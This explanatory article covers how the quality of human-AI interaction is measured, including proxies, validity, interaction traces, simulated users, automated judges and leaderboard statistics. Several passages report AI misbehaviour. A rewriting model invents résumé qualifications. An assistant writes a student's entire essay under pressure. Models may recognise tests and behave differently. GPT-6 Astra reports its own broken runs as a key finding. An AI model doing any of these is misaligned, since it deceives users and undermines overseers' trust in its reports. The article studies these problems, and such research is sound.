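# How the quality of human-AI interaction is measured, and how the measures shape what developers build

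## What interaction quality means and how a metric reaches a developer

Interaction quality is how well an exchange between a person and an AI system serves that person, during the exchange and afterwards. Several times a year, companies that build AI assistants have to decide whether a new version serves people better than the old one. They rely largely on metrics that ought to track interaction quality, such as how many users press the thumbs-up button, how many suggestions users keep, and how many people come back the next day. Because developers use these metrics both to choose between versions and to train models, a flaw in a metric can end up in the product.

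### One assistant and several meanings of "good"

Writing is among the most common uses of AI assistants. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of ChatGPT conversations in which writing made up 24% of all messages and 40% of work-related ones. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that suggests text while a person writes a job application letter. In the study, 48 people had up to 20 minutes to write a letter in response to a job posting for a customer service representative. When a writer pressed the Tab key, the editor showed up to five continuations, and the writer could insert one or ignore them all. Writers could also use a separate box to give instructions about what the suggestions should stress.

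Most applicants would judge an assistant that drafts application letters by whether employers call back, but someone with thirty applications to send may care more about saving time. Freelancer.com, an online market for short-term jobs, has a tool that drafts a letter in one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that workers sent more than 75% of its drafts within a minute. But when the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.44%. The extra editing may not be the cause, since workers may spend longer on the jobs that suit them.

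The letter should also sound like its writer. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot. People who let the chatbot write much of the text rated their essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than people who wrote alone rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with the result. They chose to rely heavily on the chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the people themselves. Even so, a satisfaction survey given after the job letter is finished could easily miss a loss of voice.

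A letter makes claims about a person's past, and the assistant should warn the writer when it has added something doubtful. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, had a model rewrite ten synthetic résumés to suit particular job adverts. With an ordinary prompt, 58 of 60 rewrites contained at least one claim that the original did not support. Those rewrites also got the highest average usefulness score in the comparison, 4.91 out of 5, partly because an invented qualification fits an advert very well. This is a small test by a single author, and the differences in usefulness were slight, but it is plausible that a scorer who looks at fit and ignores truth will reward invention.

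A final measure is whether the writer can still produce a letter without the assistant. Lira and colleagues tested this in an experiment with more than 2,200 people, all of whom took a short lesson on professional writing. Some then practised on a cover letter with an AI tool that rewrote it along the lines of the lesson, while others practised alone or not at all. The AI group typed about a quarter as many keystrokes as the people who practised alone, yet wrote better letters afterwards without AI, and were still ahead a day later. In a further experiment, people who only read an AI-revised letter learned as much as those who practised with the tool, which suggests that the benefit came from seeing the revised letter.

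Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a less encouraging result with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once the help was gone, and their assisted scores overstated what they could do alone. Both results can be true, since a rewritten letter shows how to do the job and a hint on a puzzle may not. Either way, the writer's own skill has to be tested without the tool, because the assisted letter doesn't show it.

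### Constructs, metrics and proxies

Voice, skill and the quality of a letter are constructs, which are properties that people care about but cannot observe directly. A metric is a rule that turns observations of an interaction into a number. A metric is a proxy when a developer uses it in place of a construct. Calling a metric a proxy is not a criticism, since most of the numbers in this field are proxies, but it matters whether the proxy still tracks the construct when conditions change.

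Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, built a proxy for voice. They train software to recognise authors from their writing, test it on fresh messages by the same people, have an AI assistant rewrite those messages, and test again. The drop is what they call the Idiolect Erasure Rate (an idiolect is one person's habitual way of using language):

erasure rate = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the rewrites

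On personal blogs by 50 authors, the software picked the right author 81.5% of the time before a heavy rewrite and 15% after it, an erasure rate of 66.5 percentage points. On news articles, the rate was 1 point. Each journalist in that collection kept to a fixed beat, so the software could still guess the author from the topic after the style changed. Malik and Awan also state that the rate measures only attribution by software, and that a reader who knows the writer's work might still recognise it.

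A proxy can also become less predictive over time. Cui and colleagues measured how closely the keywords of each cover letter on Freelancer.com matched the job post. Before the drafting tool arrived in April 2023, letters with a closer match tended to get more callbacks. Afterward, anyone with access could produce a close match in one click. The link between match and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers discounted a close match even in letters written without the tool. A developer who had tuned a letter assistant for keyword match would have seen the score rise, while each increase was associated with only about half as many additional callbacks as before.

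### Validity and reliability

Validity is how well a metric captures the construct it is named after. Reliability is how consistently it gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges of text, explains that systematic error harms validity and random error harms reliability.

Reliability is easier to check. Rismani and colleagues had one researcher score all the job letters for relevance, flow and tone, and a second researcher score half of them. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.70 to 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. That is high, so the two researchers applied the rubric in much the same way, but the rubric could still miss some of what makes a letter good.

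*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example of the gap. Eleven language models each wrote a letter for each of the same 500 candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models then scored every letter four times. The scores were very repeatable, typically varying by half a point or less on a ten-point scale, and the nine scorers ranked the candidates in nearly the same order. But the scores also depended on which model had written the letter. When the scorers saw only the letter, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.45 above a scorer's usual level and those by Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.53 below it. These differences shrank considerably when the scorers also saw the CV, but in the worst pairing the choice of writing model still displaced about two of every 25 well-qualified candidates.

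The Gemini letters may have been better. Pagan and colleagues trace much of the preference to measurable features such as readability and closeness to the job advert, which a writing teacher might well reward too. If so, the score has some validity as a measure of the letter, but less as a measure of the applicant, whom the employer wants to assess. The same metric can be valid for one construct and misleading for another, so nobody can judge its validity until someone names the construct.

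No single test settles validity, and researchers collect several kinds of evidence:

- For content validity, they check whether the metric covers the whole construct or, in the words of *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), "only an easily measurable subset". The rubric for relevance, flow and tone left out grammar, and it showed no difference between two groups of letters that did differ in grammatical errors.
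- For convergent validity, they check whether two metrics of the same construct agree. Lira and colleagues compared practice with AI against feedback from professional editors. AI practice came out ahead when raters scored letters against the principles from the lesson, but the two groups tied when other raters chose whom to interview.
- For predictive validity, they check whether the metric forecasts something that matters, as keyword match forecast callbacks on Freelancer.com until the drafting tool weakened the link.

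### Helpfulness, user control and calibration

Helpfulness is how far the assistant's output advances the user's goal. For the job letter, a helpful output could be a sentence the writer was struggling to find. Fluency alone doesn't reliably indicate helpfulness. In the interview *On the subjectivity of human-language model interactions*, Mina Lee, who built the CoAuthor platform that Rismani and colleagues adapted, says that people chatting with a model liked slightly less fluent but more specific replies at least as much as more fluent ones.

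User control is the user's ability to decide what the system does, correct it, and make their own decisions. In the letter editor, this includes asking for suggestions only when wanted, steering them with instructions, and deleting what does not fit. Part of this control is visible in the interaction trace, the time-ordered record of what the user did and what the system showed.

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches the share of its claims that are correct. If the assistant marks ten claims in a letter as 80% certain, about eight of them should be true. An assistant that mentions an invented certificate as confidently as a real one is badly calibrated, even if the sentence reads well.

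One of these can rise while another falls. Rismani and colleagues planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. Half the participants watched a video on how to use the tool, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it works. The second group rated the tool as easier to use, although the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. They also accepted more faulty suggestions per word and finished with more errors in their letters. Both groups felt equally in control. A team that looked only at the ease-of-use rating would adopt the longer video, while one that looked only at felt control would have no reason to prefer either. Calibration can also conflict with helpfulness. A warning beside every doubtful date makes the letter safer but may well annoy a writer who wants to finish.

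Writers can use more AI text and still feel more ownership of the result. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes an assistant that matched its suggestions to a sample of the writer's own prose. Writers used about 5 percentage points more AI text, and their sense of ownership also increased.

### How a number changes an assistant

An assistant starts as a base model, a large neural network that has learned to predict the next word from a vast amount of text. It can continue a job letter, but it may just as readily imitate a bad letter as a good one. Developers then train it on examples of good answers. For the letter, an example might pair a half-finished paragraph with the sentence a skilled writer would add next.

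The next stage is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the developer rates them with scores called reward signals, then adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. OpenAI considers several things, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape how the finished model behaves. If the letter assistant's only signal were whether the writer inserted its suggestion, training would favour sentences that people insert, whether or not they are true.

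Reinforcement learning is one of four routes by which a metric reaches a developer's choices:

1. Developers use the metric as a reward signal, and training makes high-scoring outputs more common.
2. Developers use it as a test before launch, comparing a candidate version with the current one and then releasing the candidate or holding it back.
3. Managers set it as a growth target for a product team, for instance the share of letter writers who return within a week, and the team builds features that raise it.
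4. An outside organisation publishes it as a ranking of models, which buyers and the press read, so developers have a reason to work on whatever the ranking counts.

An invalid metric does harm through any of these routes. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on tests for language models, lists misdirected research among the consequences of weak validity. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the way a test combines its items into one score determines which capabilities laboratories invest in next.

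A developer can also use the same metric both to train a model and to test it. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT to its reward signals. Its launch process already included A/B tests, which compare results from randomly chosen groups of users given different versions, and thumbs ratings were among those results. If people press thumbs-up for the wrong reasons, a model trained on their ratings will tend to do well in a test that also counts thumbs ratings.

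## Recording and scoring a whole interaction

Most tests of language models leave the user out. A researcher gives the model a fixed question, takes one answer and scores it. *Measuring what Matters* covers 445 articles. In 81.3% of them, researchers scored at least some answers by checking whether they exactly matched a correct answer. Researchers used any human ratings in only 13.0%.

Scoring only the first response is fine for arithmetic, but a person writing a job letter rarely takes the first suggestion and stops. The writer may reject it, reword the instruction, accept the next suggestion and then cut half of it. An assistant that starts badly but responds well to correction could serve this writer better than one that starts well and then ignores instructions, but it would get a lower score if only the first suggestion counted.

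People also care about how a system behaves while it works. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) collected 91 files of standing instructions that software engineers had written for a coding agent, a model that carries out a programming task over many steps. The engineers wanted reliable, readable code, but they also told the agent to ask for help when stuck, to get approval for a plan before acting and to leave unrelated code alone. A test that only runs the finished code would not check whether the agent followed most of these instructions.

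### How HALIE records an interaction

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) proposed HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation), a framework for recording and scoring the whole exchange. The framework is based on the observation that people use a language model only as part of a system, which also includes the interface and the software that turns a click into a request to the model.

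The framework describes any such system in terms of states, actions and a transition function. A state is everything the system needs to know at one moment. In the job letter editor that Rismani and colleagues studied, this would include the letter so far, the text in the instruction box and any suggestions on the screen. It can also include things the user doesn't see, such as stored earlier exchanges. An action is anything the user does through the interface, such as typing a character, pressing Tab or picking a suggestion. The transition function takes the current state and the user's action and produces the next state:

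next state = Transition(current state, action)

If the writer types a character, the function adds it to the letter. If the writer presses Tab, the system builds a prompt from the current state, sends it to the model, and displays the output. The developer has made a choice at every step. Leaving the writer's instructions out of the prompt gives the writer less control, however good the model is, and displaying five suggestions gives the writer more to read than displaying one.

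In this notation, the interaction trace is a list of states and actions:

trace = [(state 1, action 1), (state 2, action 2), …]

A researcher can use a trace to replay the session and measure how often the writer asked for suggestions, how long each sentence took, and how much of each accepted suggestion the writer kept.

Lee and colleagues then sort metrics by three choices. A metric can score the output, such as the finished letter, or the process of producing it. It can be a first-person measure, which is a judgement by the person who used the system, or a third-party measure, which comes from someone (or some program) that did not. And it can concern quality, such as accuracy, or preference, such as enjoyment. Two options for each choice make eight kinds of metric:

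| What the metric scores | Whose judgement | Criterion | Example from HALIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | User | Preference | Enjoyment of solving a crossword with the assistant |
| Process | User | Quality | How helpful the assistant was during a quiz |
| Process | Third party | Preference | Number of messages during a crossword, as a sign of engagement |
| Process | Third party | Quality | Number of messages per quiz question, as a sign of effort |
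| Output | User | Preference | Satisfaction with the finished sentences |
| Output | User | Quality | Whether a summary agrees with its source |
| Output | Third party | Preference | How interesting a reader finds a sentence |
| Output | Third party | Quality | Share of quiz answers that are correct |

Standard tests use only the kind of measure in the bottom row. The table also shows that the same number of messages can mean opposite things in different tasks. In a quiz, many messages suggest that the user is struggling to get an answer, so fewer is better. In a crossword, which people do partly for fun, many messages may mean that they are enjoying themselves. A developer who reused the message count in another product without checking what it meant there could end up rewarding frustration.

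### What HALIE found with the models of 2022

Lee and colleagues collected 1,015 traces from paid online workers across five tasks: chatting about a social situation, answering quiz questions, solving crosswords, correcting summaries and writing metaphors. They compared four models: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci) and Jumbo, from AI21 Labs. OpenAI had trained TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage to follow instructions, while Davinci and Jumbo only continued text.

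In the quiz, 342 people answered half of the questions with a model's help and half without. Overall, TextDavinci helped people most. Its users got 69% right, and no other model's users got above 54%. Within topics, a model's accuracy when it answered by itself was a poorer guide to how well its users did. On nutrition, TextBabbage was the least accurate of the four models by itself, yet its users tied for the best results. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the most accurate by itself and Jumbo the least, but people did better with Jumbo. Lee and colleagues say that such reversals were in the minority, and there were only six questions per topic, so the results show that reversals can happen but not how often.

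The traces partly explain this, because they show that people changed how they used the models. Over a session, they phrased fewer prompts as questions and more often included the answer options. One Davinci user discovered that typing the start of a sentence, such as "cancer is caused by", worked better than asking what causes cancer. A test with fixed prompts cannot capture this kind of learning.

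The crossword results suggest that users' ratings are an unreliable measure of how much a model helped. The 350 players rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but its users filled in significantly more correct letters on only one puzzle and did significantly worse on another. Lee and colleagues suspect that players believed the model's fluent, confident errors. For instance, when a player asked which US vice president had resigned, TextDavinci answered Richard Nixon, who resigned as president.

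Third-party raters can also miss what users need. In the summary task, 39 people edited machine-written summaries to correct them, and other people rated the originals. The third-party raters judged 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with their source, against 65% of TextDavinci's. But the editors changed about 16 words in each TextBabbage summary and 12 in each TextDavinci one, and they found TextDavinci more helpful. TextBabbage had copied much longer passages from the source, which keeps a summary accurate but seems to have left the editors with more work.

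Mina Lee's remark that people liked specific replies comes from the chat task. The 189 participants scored TextDavinci higher than Davinci on most questions, including whether replies made sense (94% against 89%). They scored Davinci higher on specificity (92% against 83%), and the two models tied when participants marked the replies that put them off talking to the chatbot again. A developer who picked the model that scored higher on the most metrics would have rejected the one with more specific replies, though specificity may have been what users valued most.

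The metaphor task is the closest to using a writing assistant. For each metaphor, 32 people had ten minutes to write as many sentences expressing it as they could, with suggestions from one of the models. Researchers often use the number of edits to judge how useful a suggestion was, and by this metric TextDavinci narrowly came first. Writers changed 4.79 words per accepted suggestion with TextDavinci and 4.83 with Davinci. But with Davinci they spent less time on a sentence (0.60 minutes, compared with 0.74) and made fewer requests for suggestions (0.77, compared with 0.92).

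The edit count covers only the suggestions that people accepted, so it leaves out the effort of reading and rejecting the others, which made up about half of TextDavinci's suggestions. The differences in time and requests were not statistically significant, so Davinci may not really have been quicker. The task does show that two sensible metrics of effort can favour different models.

These rankings are out of date because developers have since trained models specifically for conversation. Lee and colleagues expected such training to narrow the gap between how well a model scores alone and how useful it is to a user. Their participants were also paid workers in single sessions, who had less at stake than someone applying for a job. The recording method remains much more useful than the results because it works with any model and any interface.

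### Replacing the user with a model

Studies like this are slow and expensive. The crossword task alone took 350 people up to half an hour each, and a developer would have to recruit a new group for every new version. A cheaper method replaces the person with a simulated user, a language model that is given a description of a person and a goal and then chats with the assistant. Another model, the automated judge, scores the transcript. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a document-writing conversation at $6.50 with a person and about $0.10 with a simulated user.

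Lee and colleagues say their framework may not apply when a model stands in for the human. Their caution makes sense because four of the eight kinds of metric need someone who has experienced the interaction.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, used this cheaper method to examine whether ten models support or undermine their users' wellbeing. Their pipeline, published in October 2026, works as follows:

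1. The researchers define metrics, each of which names a behaviour that a reader could spot in a transcript. They took 809 from 26 sets of tests, some already published and some newly submitted by experts. Of these, 460 describe desirable behaviours, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe harmful ones, such as making value judgements for them.
2. A model writes three scenarios for each metric, and each scenario has a teenage and an adult version. It specifies a person, what that person wants, and a hidden aim, which is to make the assistant fail.
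3. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six turns. At certain turns it has to make a planned move, such as stressing a deadline, so that every assistant faces similar pressure. It words each message to fit the assistant's last reply.
4. GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge, receives the transcript and a definition of the behaviour, and outputs whether the behaviour occurred. Its instructions don't include whether the behaviour counts as desirable or harmful.
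5. Software converts the verdict into a pass or a fail. An assistant passes if a desirable behaviour occurred or a harmful one did not.

Testing ten models on six scenarios for each of 809 metrics produced 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of those that tested for harm. This gap doesn't prove that avoiding harm is harder, because the two sets of metrics cover different behaviours. The models differed far more in how often they avoided harmful behaviours, from 29.8% to 68.4%, than in how often they showed desirable ones, from 59.2% to 75.1%.

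The assistants scored low on user agency, which covers the user's part in making decisions. They showed 56.0% of the desirable behaviours and avoided 43.9% of the harmful ones. They scored lower on learning, at 45.9% and 16.3% respectively. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The assistant first asked for the student's own ideas. Under more pressure, it wrote the entire essay, which it described as "ready to paste in", and later it refused to invent citations. The researchers might have recorded an attempt at teaching if they had scored only the first reply, and would have recorded honesty if they had scored only the refusal.

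On seven metrics about intruding on a user's planning, all ten models failed in every conversation, which looks too bad to be true. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to check the definitions and verdicts before anyone blames the models.

### How realistic are simulated users?

Direct comparisons of simulated and real users were still scarce in September 2025, according to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025). Several have appeared since, and the most thorough is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026). They had 451 people play the customers in 165 customer service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. Then 31 language models played the same customers, talking to the same assistant. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models,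 completing up to 77.8%.

The simulated customers were easier to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and it used less accusatory language. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. A person might say only that they needed help with a return, leaving the assistant to ask for the details, while a simulated customer was more likely to give the name, email address and order number at once. Such a test could therefore miss that an assistant is poor at asking for missing information or calming someone down.

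Outside OpenAI's range, more capable models were not reliably more lifelike. Zhou and colleagues gave one model instructions based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The human participants were paid to play a part and may have been calmer than a traveller who has really missed a flight, so the true gap between the models and real users could be larger.

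*Lost in Simulation* (2026) used similar tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and also reports that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people.

The evidence for simulated users is more encouraging for writing tasks. Dou and colleagues collected 909 real conversations, about half on writing documents such as emails or blog posts and the rest on maths tutoring. They then had models play the users and compared the resulting ratings of nine assistants with people's ratings. On documents, the correlation was 0.55 with a basic simulated user, where 1 would mean the same ranking. It rose to 0.70 when the simulated user also had a detailed profile of a real person, including what they wanted from the document and how they wrote their messages.

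There are reasons to be cautious about the 0.70 figure. Dou and colleagues drew the profiles from real users' conversations, so the method requires studying people first. The figure also compares averages over groups of conversations, which hide how much individuals differ. When two people worked on the same topic with the same assistant, they gave it different ratings 78.5% of the time. People also rated seven of the nine assistants about equally on documents, so some of the agreement may come from recognising the two weak ones. A developer choosing between two good versions needs a more precise measure.

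Simulated users have so far done badly at reproducing people's decisions about whether to accept an answer without checking it. In an earlier experiment, people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose either to rely on it or to look the answer up. They relied on confident openings more than 80% of the time and on hesitant ones less than 15% of the time. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave the same questions to several language models. Even the closest match differed from the human results by 22.5 percentage points on average, and one small model never relied on the AI. The models were older and freely available, so a stronger one might do better, and Wang and Hu compared them with only one published table of human results.

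Unlike the polite customers, ImpactBench's simulated users have instructions to push the assistant into failing. Ten reviewers from the project rated 81% of a sample of conversations as somewhat or very realistic, but rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71%. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that the failure rates therefore do not estimate how often assistants misbehave in ordinary use. They also could not rule out that some models identified the conversations as tests and behaved differently as a result.

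### What automated judges get wrong

Nineteen outside experts checked a sample of ImpactBench's verdicts. On four metrics, enough of them read the same conversations to form a majority view, and the judge agreed with the majority in 83.3% of cases. Some of this agreement is luck, since two people who decided by flipping coins would agree half the time. A statistic known as Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

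kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report a kappa of 0.667, which implies a chance agreement of about 50%, since (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.667. The judge's agreement was therefore two thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

That's respectable, but it comes from four of the 809 metrics and probably only 36 conversations. Two experts also gave the same verdict only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the metric. They agreed least about whether an assistant had supported a learner step by step. The definition of that metric seems to leave a lot open, which would limit how accurate a judge using it could be.

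The judge is not perfectly consistent either. When the researchers ran it three times on the same 240 cases, all three verdicts matched in 82.5% of them. These random errors mostly average out over thousands of conversations. A systematic bias is more serious because a larger sample doesn't remove it.

Zhou and colleagues found such a bias when they had GPT-5.1 rate customer service conversations that people had taken part in and rated themselves. The model overrated how human the assistant seemed by more than half the width of the scale. It also overestimated how likely people were to use the assistant again, and slightly underrated task success. A team that relied on the model's ratings would conclude that its users were happier than they were.

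Judges may also be better at scoring some parts of the experience than others. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had several models score seven aspects of an interaction, such as whether the assistant took the initiative at the right moment and how much mental effort it demanded. The correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.52 to 0.78.

ImpactBench may also be open to favouritism, because its judge and simulated user, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, are among the ten models it ranks. They came second and third on desirable behaviours. Dou and colleagues tested five older models as judges and found no sign that any of them favoured its own output. But the models that scored job letters for Pagan and colleagues gave different scores depending on which model had written the letter. The simplest way to settle the question for ImpactBench would be to rescore the transcripts with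 a judge from a company that has no model in the ranking.

Using a fixed rule instead of a judge has its own problems. In the customer service tasks, a program checks whether the company's database ended in the expected state. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. The program doesn't allow for acceptable alternative solutions. Customers can also be wrong, since they can't see the database and may not notice that the assistant changed the wrong order.

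As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers compare assistants broadly with simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and report whether the ranking stays the same. Lee and colleagues had already argued that researchers need to run a human evaluation at least once to find out which automatic metrics match results from real users.

### From scored behaviour to effects on people

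Even with a lifelike user and a flawless judge, a transcript shows only what the assistant did. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that ImpactBench measures proxies. An assistant can pass a metric for supporting agency without its users becoming more independent. Six turns are also too few to show gradual changes such as growing dependence or loss of skill.

In writing tasks, an AI's behaviour can be a poor guide to its effect on the user. ImpactBench counts completing a student's task without any teaching as harmful. That fits Wu and colleagues' results on logic puzzles, but not those of Lira and colleagues, where people learned from only reading AI-revised letters after a short lesson. If the lesson made the difference, the same finished letter could help one user learn and weaken another's skills, and a judge with only the transcript could not tell which had happened.

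*Measuring what Matters* found that 53.4% of the articles it reviewed offered some evidence that their tests were valid, and 31.2% compared the test with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. ImpactBench is more careful than most, since it reports margins of error and expert checks. But outside experts judged that its example conversations properly tested a metric in only 20 of 33 assessments.

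A direct check would be an experiment with real users. For a letter-writing assistant, researchers could give one group of applicants a version that scores well on supporting learning and another group a version that scores badly. A month later, they could compare the letters that both groups write without the assistant.

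## Measuring helpfulness

Developers judge helpfulness by what users say about an answer, what experts say about the finished work, and whether people do a task better with the assistant than without it. User opinions are the cheapest of these to collect, so developers have far more of them.

### What users say

The simplest way to measure helpfulness is to ask users. A chatbot can show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer or request a score out of five. Users know what they were trying to do, which an outside judge has to guess. But two users who find an answer equally helpful may score it differently, and users who rate answers may differ from the many who never do.

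Head-to-head votes avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently. On LMArena, a website where the public compares models, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then combines the votes into a ranking. Ranking models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer is preferred, would place a mediocre model too high if it mostly faced weak opponents.

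LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, as Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues explain in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026). It gives every language model a single score and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. On the usual scale, which comes from chess ratings, the formula is:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

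Turning the formula around gives the gap that corresponds to a win rate p:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

If voters prefer assistant A's job letters to assistant B's 58% of the time, the odds are 0.58 / 0.42, or about 1.38. The base-10 logarithm of 1.38 is about 0.14, and A's lead is 400 times that, or about 56 points. Voters would still prefer B's letter 42 times out of 100, even though a 56-point lead may look large on a leaderboard. A 100-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 64%, and a 400-point lead to odds of ten to one.

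With many models, software searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. These scores also predict results for pairs that voters never compared. If A beats B 58% of the time and B beats C 58% of the time, the two score gaps add up to 112 points, so A should beat C about 66% of the time. This is useful when a site lists dozens of models and few pairs have many votes.

The prediction depends on the strong assumption that all voters share one idea of quality. Haghtalab and colleagues use an example of six models, a to f, to show what can go wrong. In one imaginary population, 60% of people rank the models from a down to f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In another, tastes are mixed, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. For every pair of models, the votes split the same way in both populations, so the Bradley-Terry ranking is also the same, with a, b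 and c on top. Anyone in the mixed population who tries the top three will find their favourite, but 40% of people in the divided population will find only the three models they like least.

Something similar could happen with job letters if most applicants liked a full page and a large minority wanted three short paragraphs. Applicants in the minority would see the assistant they would prefer at the bottom of the ranking and might reasonably conclude that it was bad.

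A model that wins a majority of votes against every other model can also fail to come first in the ranking, as Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. Suppose A beats both B and C with 51% of the vote, while B beats C with 90%. If each pair is compared equally often, B gets the highest score because it beats C by so much, even though most voters prefer A to B. Neither result is absurd, but a developer who takes the top-ranked model to be the one most people would choose has misunderstood the ranking.

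### Length, formatting and style adjustment

People comparing two answers tend to favour the longer one and to like headings, bullet points and bold type. Seeing that an answer looks thorough takes less effort than checking whether it is correct. It is also much easier for a developer to make answers longer than to make them better.

Statisticians deal with this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model. For each vote, software counts features such as the number of words, headings and list items in both answers, then estimates how much each feature affects the result. In points on the same scale:

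400 × log₁₀(odds that A wins) = (score of A − score of B) + style weight × (style of A − style of B)

The software estimates the scores and the style weight together. It can separate them because length varies from one comparison to the next, even between the same two models. If model A beats model B much more often when A's answer is longer, the style weight goes up.

In the job letter example, suppose that A's letters are typically 100 words longer than B's, and that 100 extra words are worth 35 points, as estimated from the votes. Subtracting those 35 points from A's 56-point lead leaves about 21. That corresponds to a win rate of about 53%, the model's prediction for letters of equal length.

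Whether 53% is a better estimate of helpfulness than 58% depends on why people preferred the longer letters. The adjustment removes a bias if they were merely impressed by the length, but it removes part of what made A helpful if the extra 100 words described relevant experience that B left out. A developer can't tell which from the votes alone, but could find out by asking experts to read a sample of the letters, or by shortening the longer letters to match the shorter ones without losing content and running the vote again.

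The adjustment also covers only features that software can count, such as length and the number of bullet points, so it misses flattery that doesn't change them.

### What experts say about the result

An expert can spend an hour reviewing work that a voter would look at for a minute, and can notice mistakes that the user doesn't know enough to find. Staff at the research group Epoch AI tested AI models on tasks from their own jobs, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. They wrote rubrics listing what they would expect from a colleague's work, then graded the models' work against them by hand.

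Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many standard tests. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when staff graded real work in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard on average, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A company choosing between them by the index would have had no reason to expect such a large difference.

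One explanation is that an index can hide differences between fields. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares two earlier versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. Another explanation is that standard tests favour tasks that are easy to grade. Much of Epoch AI's work involves judgement, such as deciding which finding matters most, and Hong found the models weak at this. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a reason not to replace the human graders with a model.

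An earlier round gives a better idea of what such a score means. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes some of the work behind that score. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still drew a chart too crowded to read easily.

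A colleague might have spotted either problem quickly, but would have had to look at the work. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that the assistant saves 65% of the effort, because fixing the work could take longer than starting again if the missing 35% includes the main conclusion.

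Epoch AI's grades have limits too. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round had 11 tasks, so one bad result can noticeably shift a model's average. Staff had also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Dropping such tasks helps show what AI still can't do, but it makes the average lower than it would be for the whole job. The grades also reflect one organisation's standard, and which model ranks best at real work depends a lot on whose work is tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of 206 work tasks, in fields such as finance, law and chip design, although they thought it poor at software engineering.

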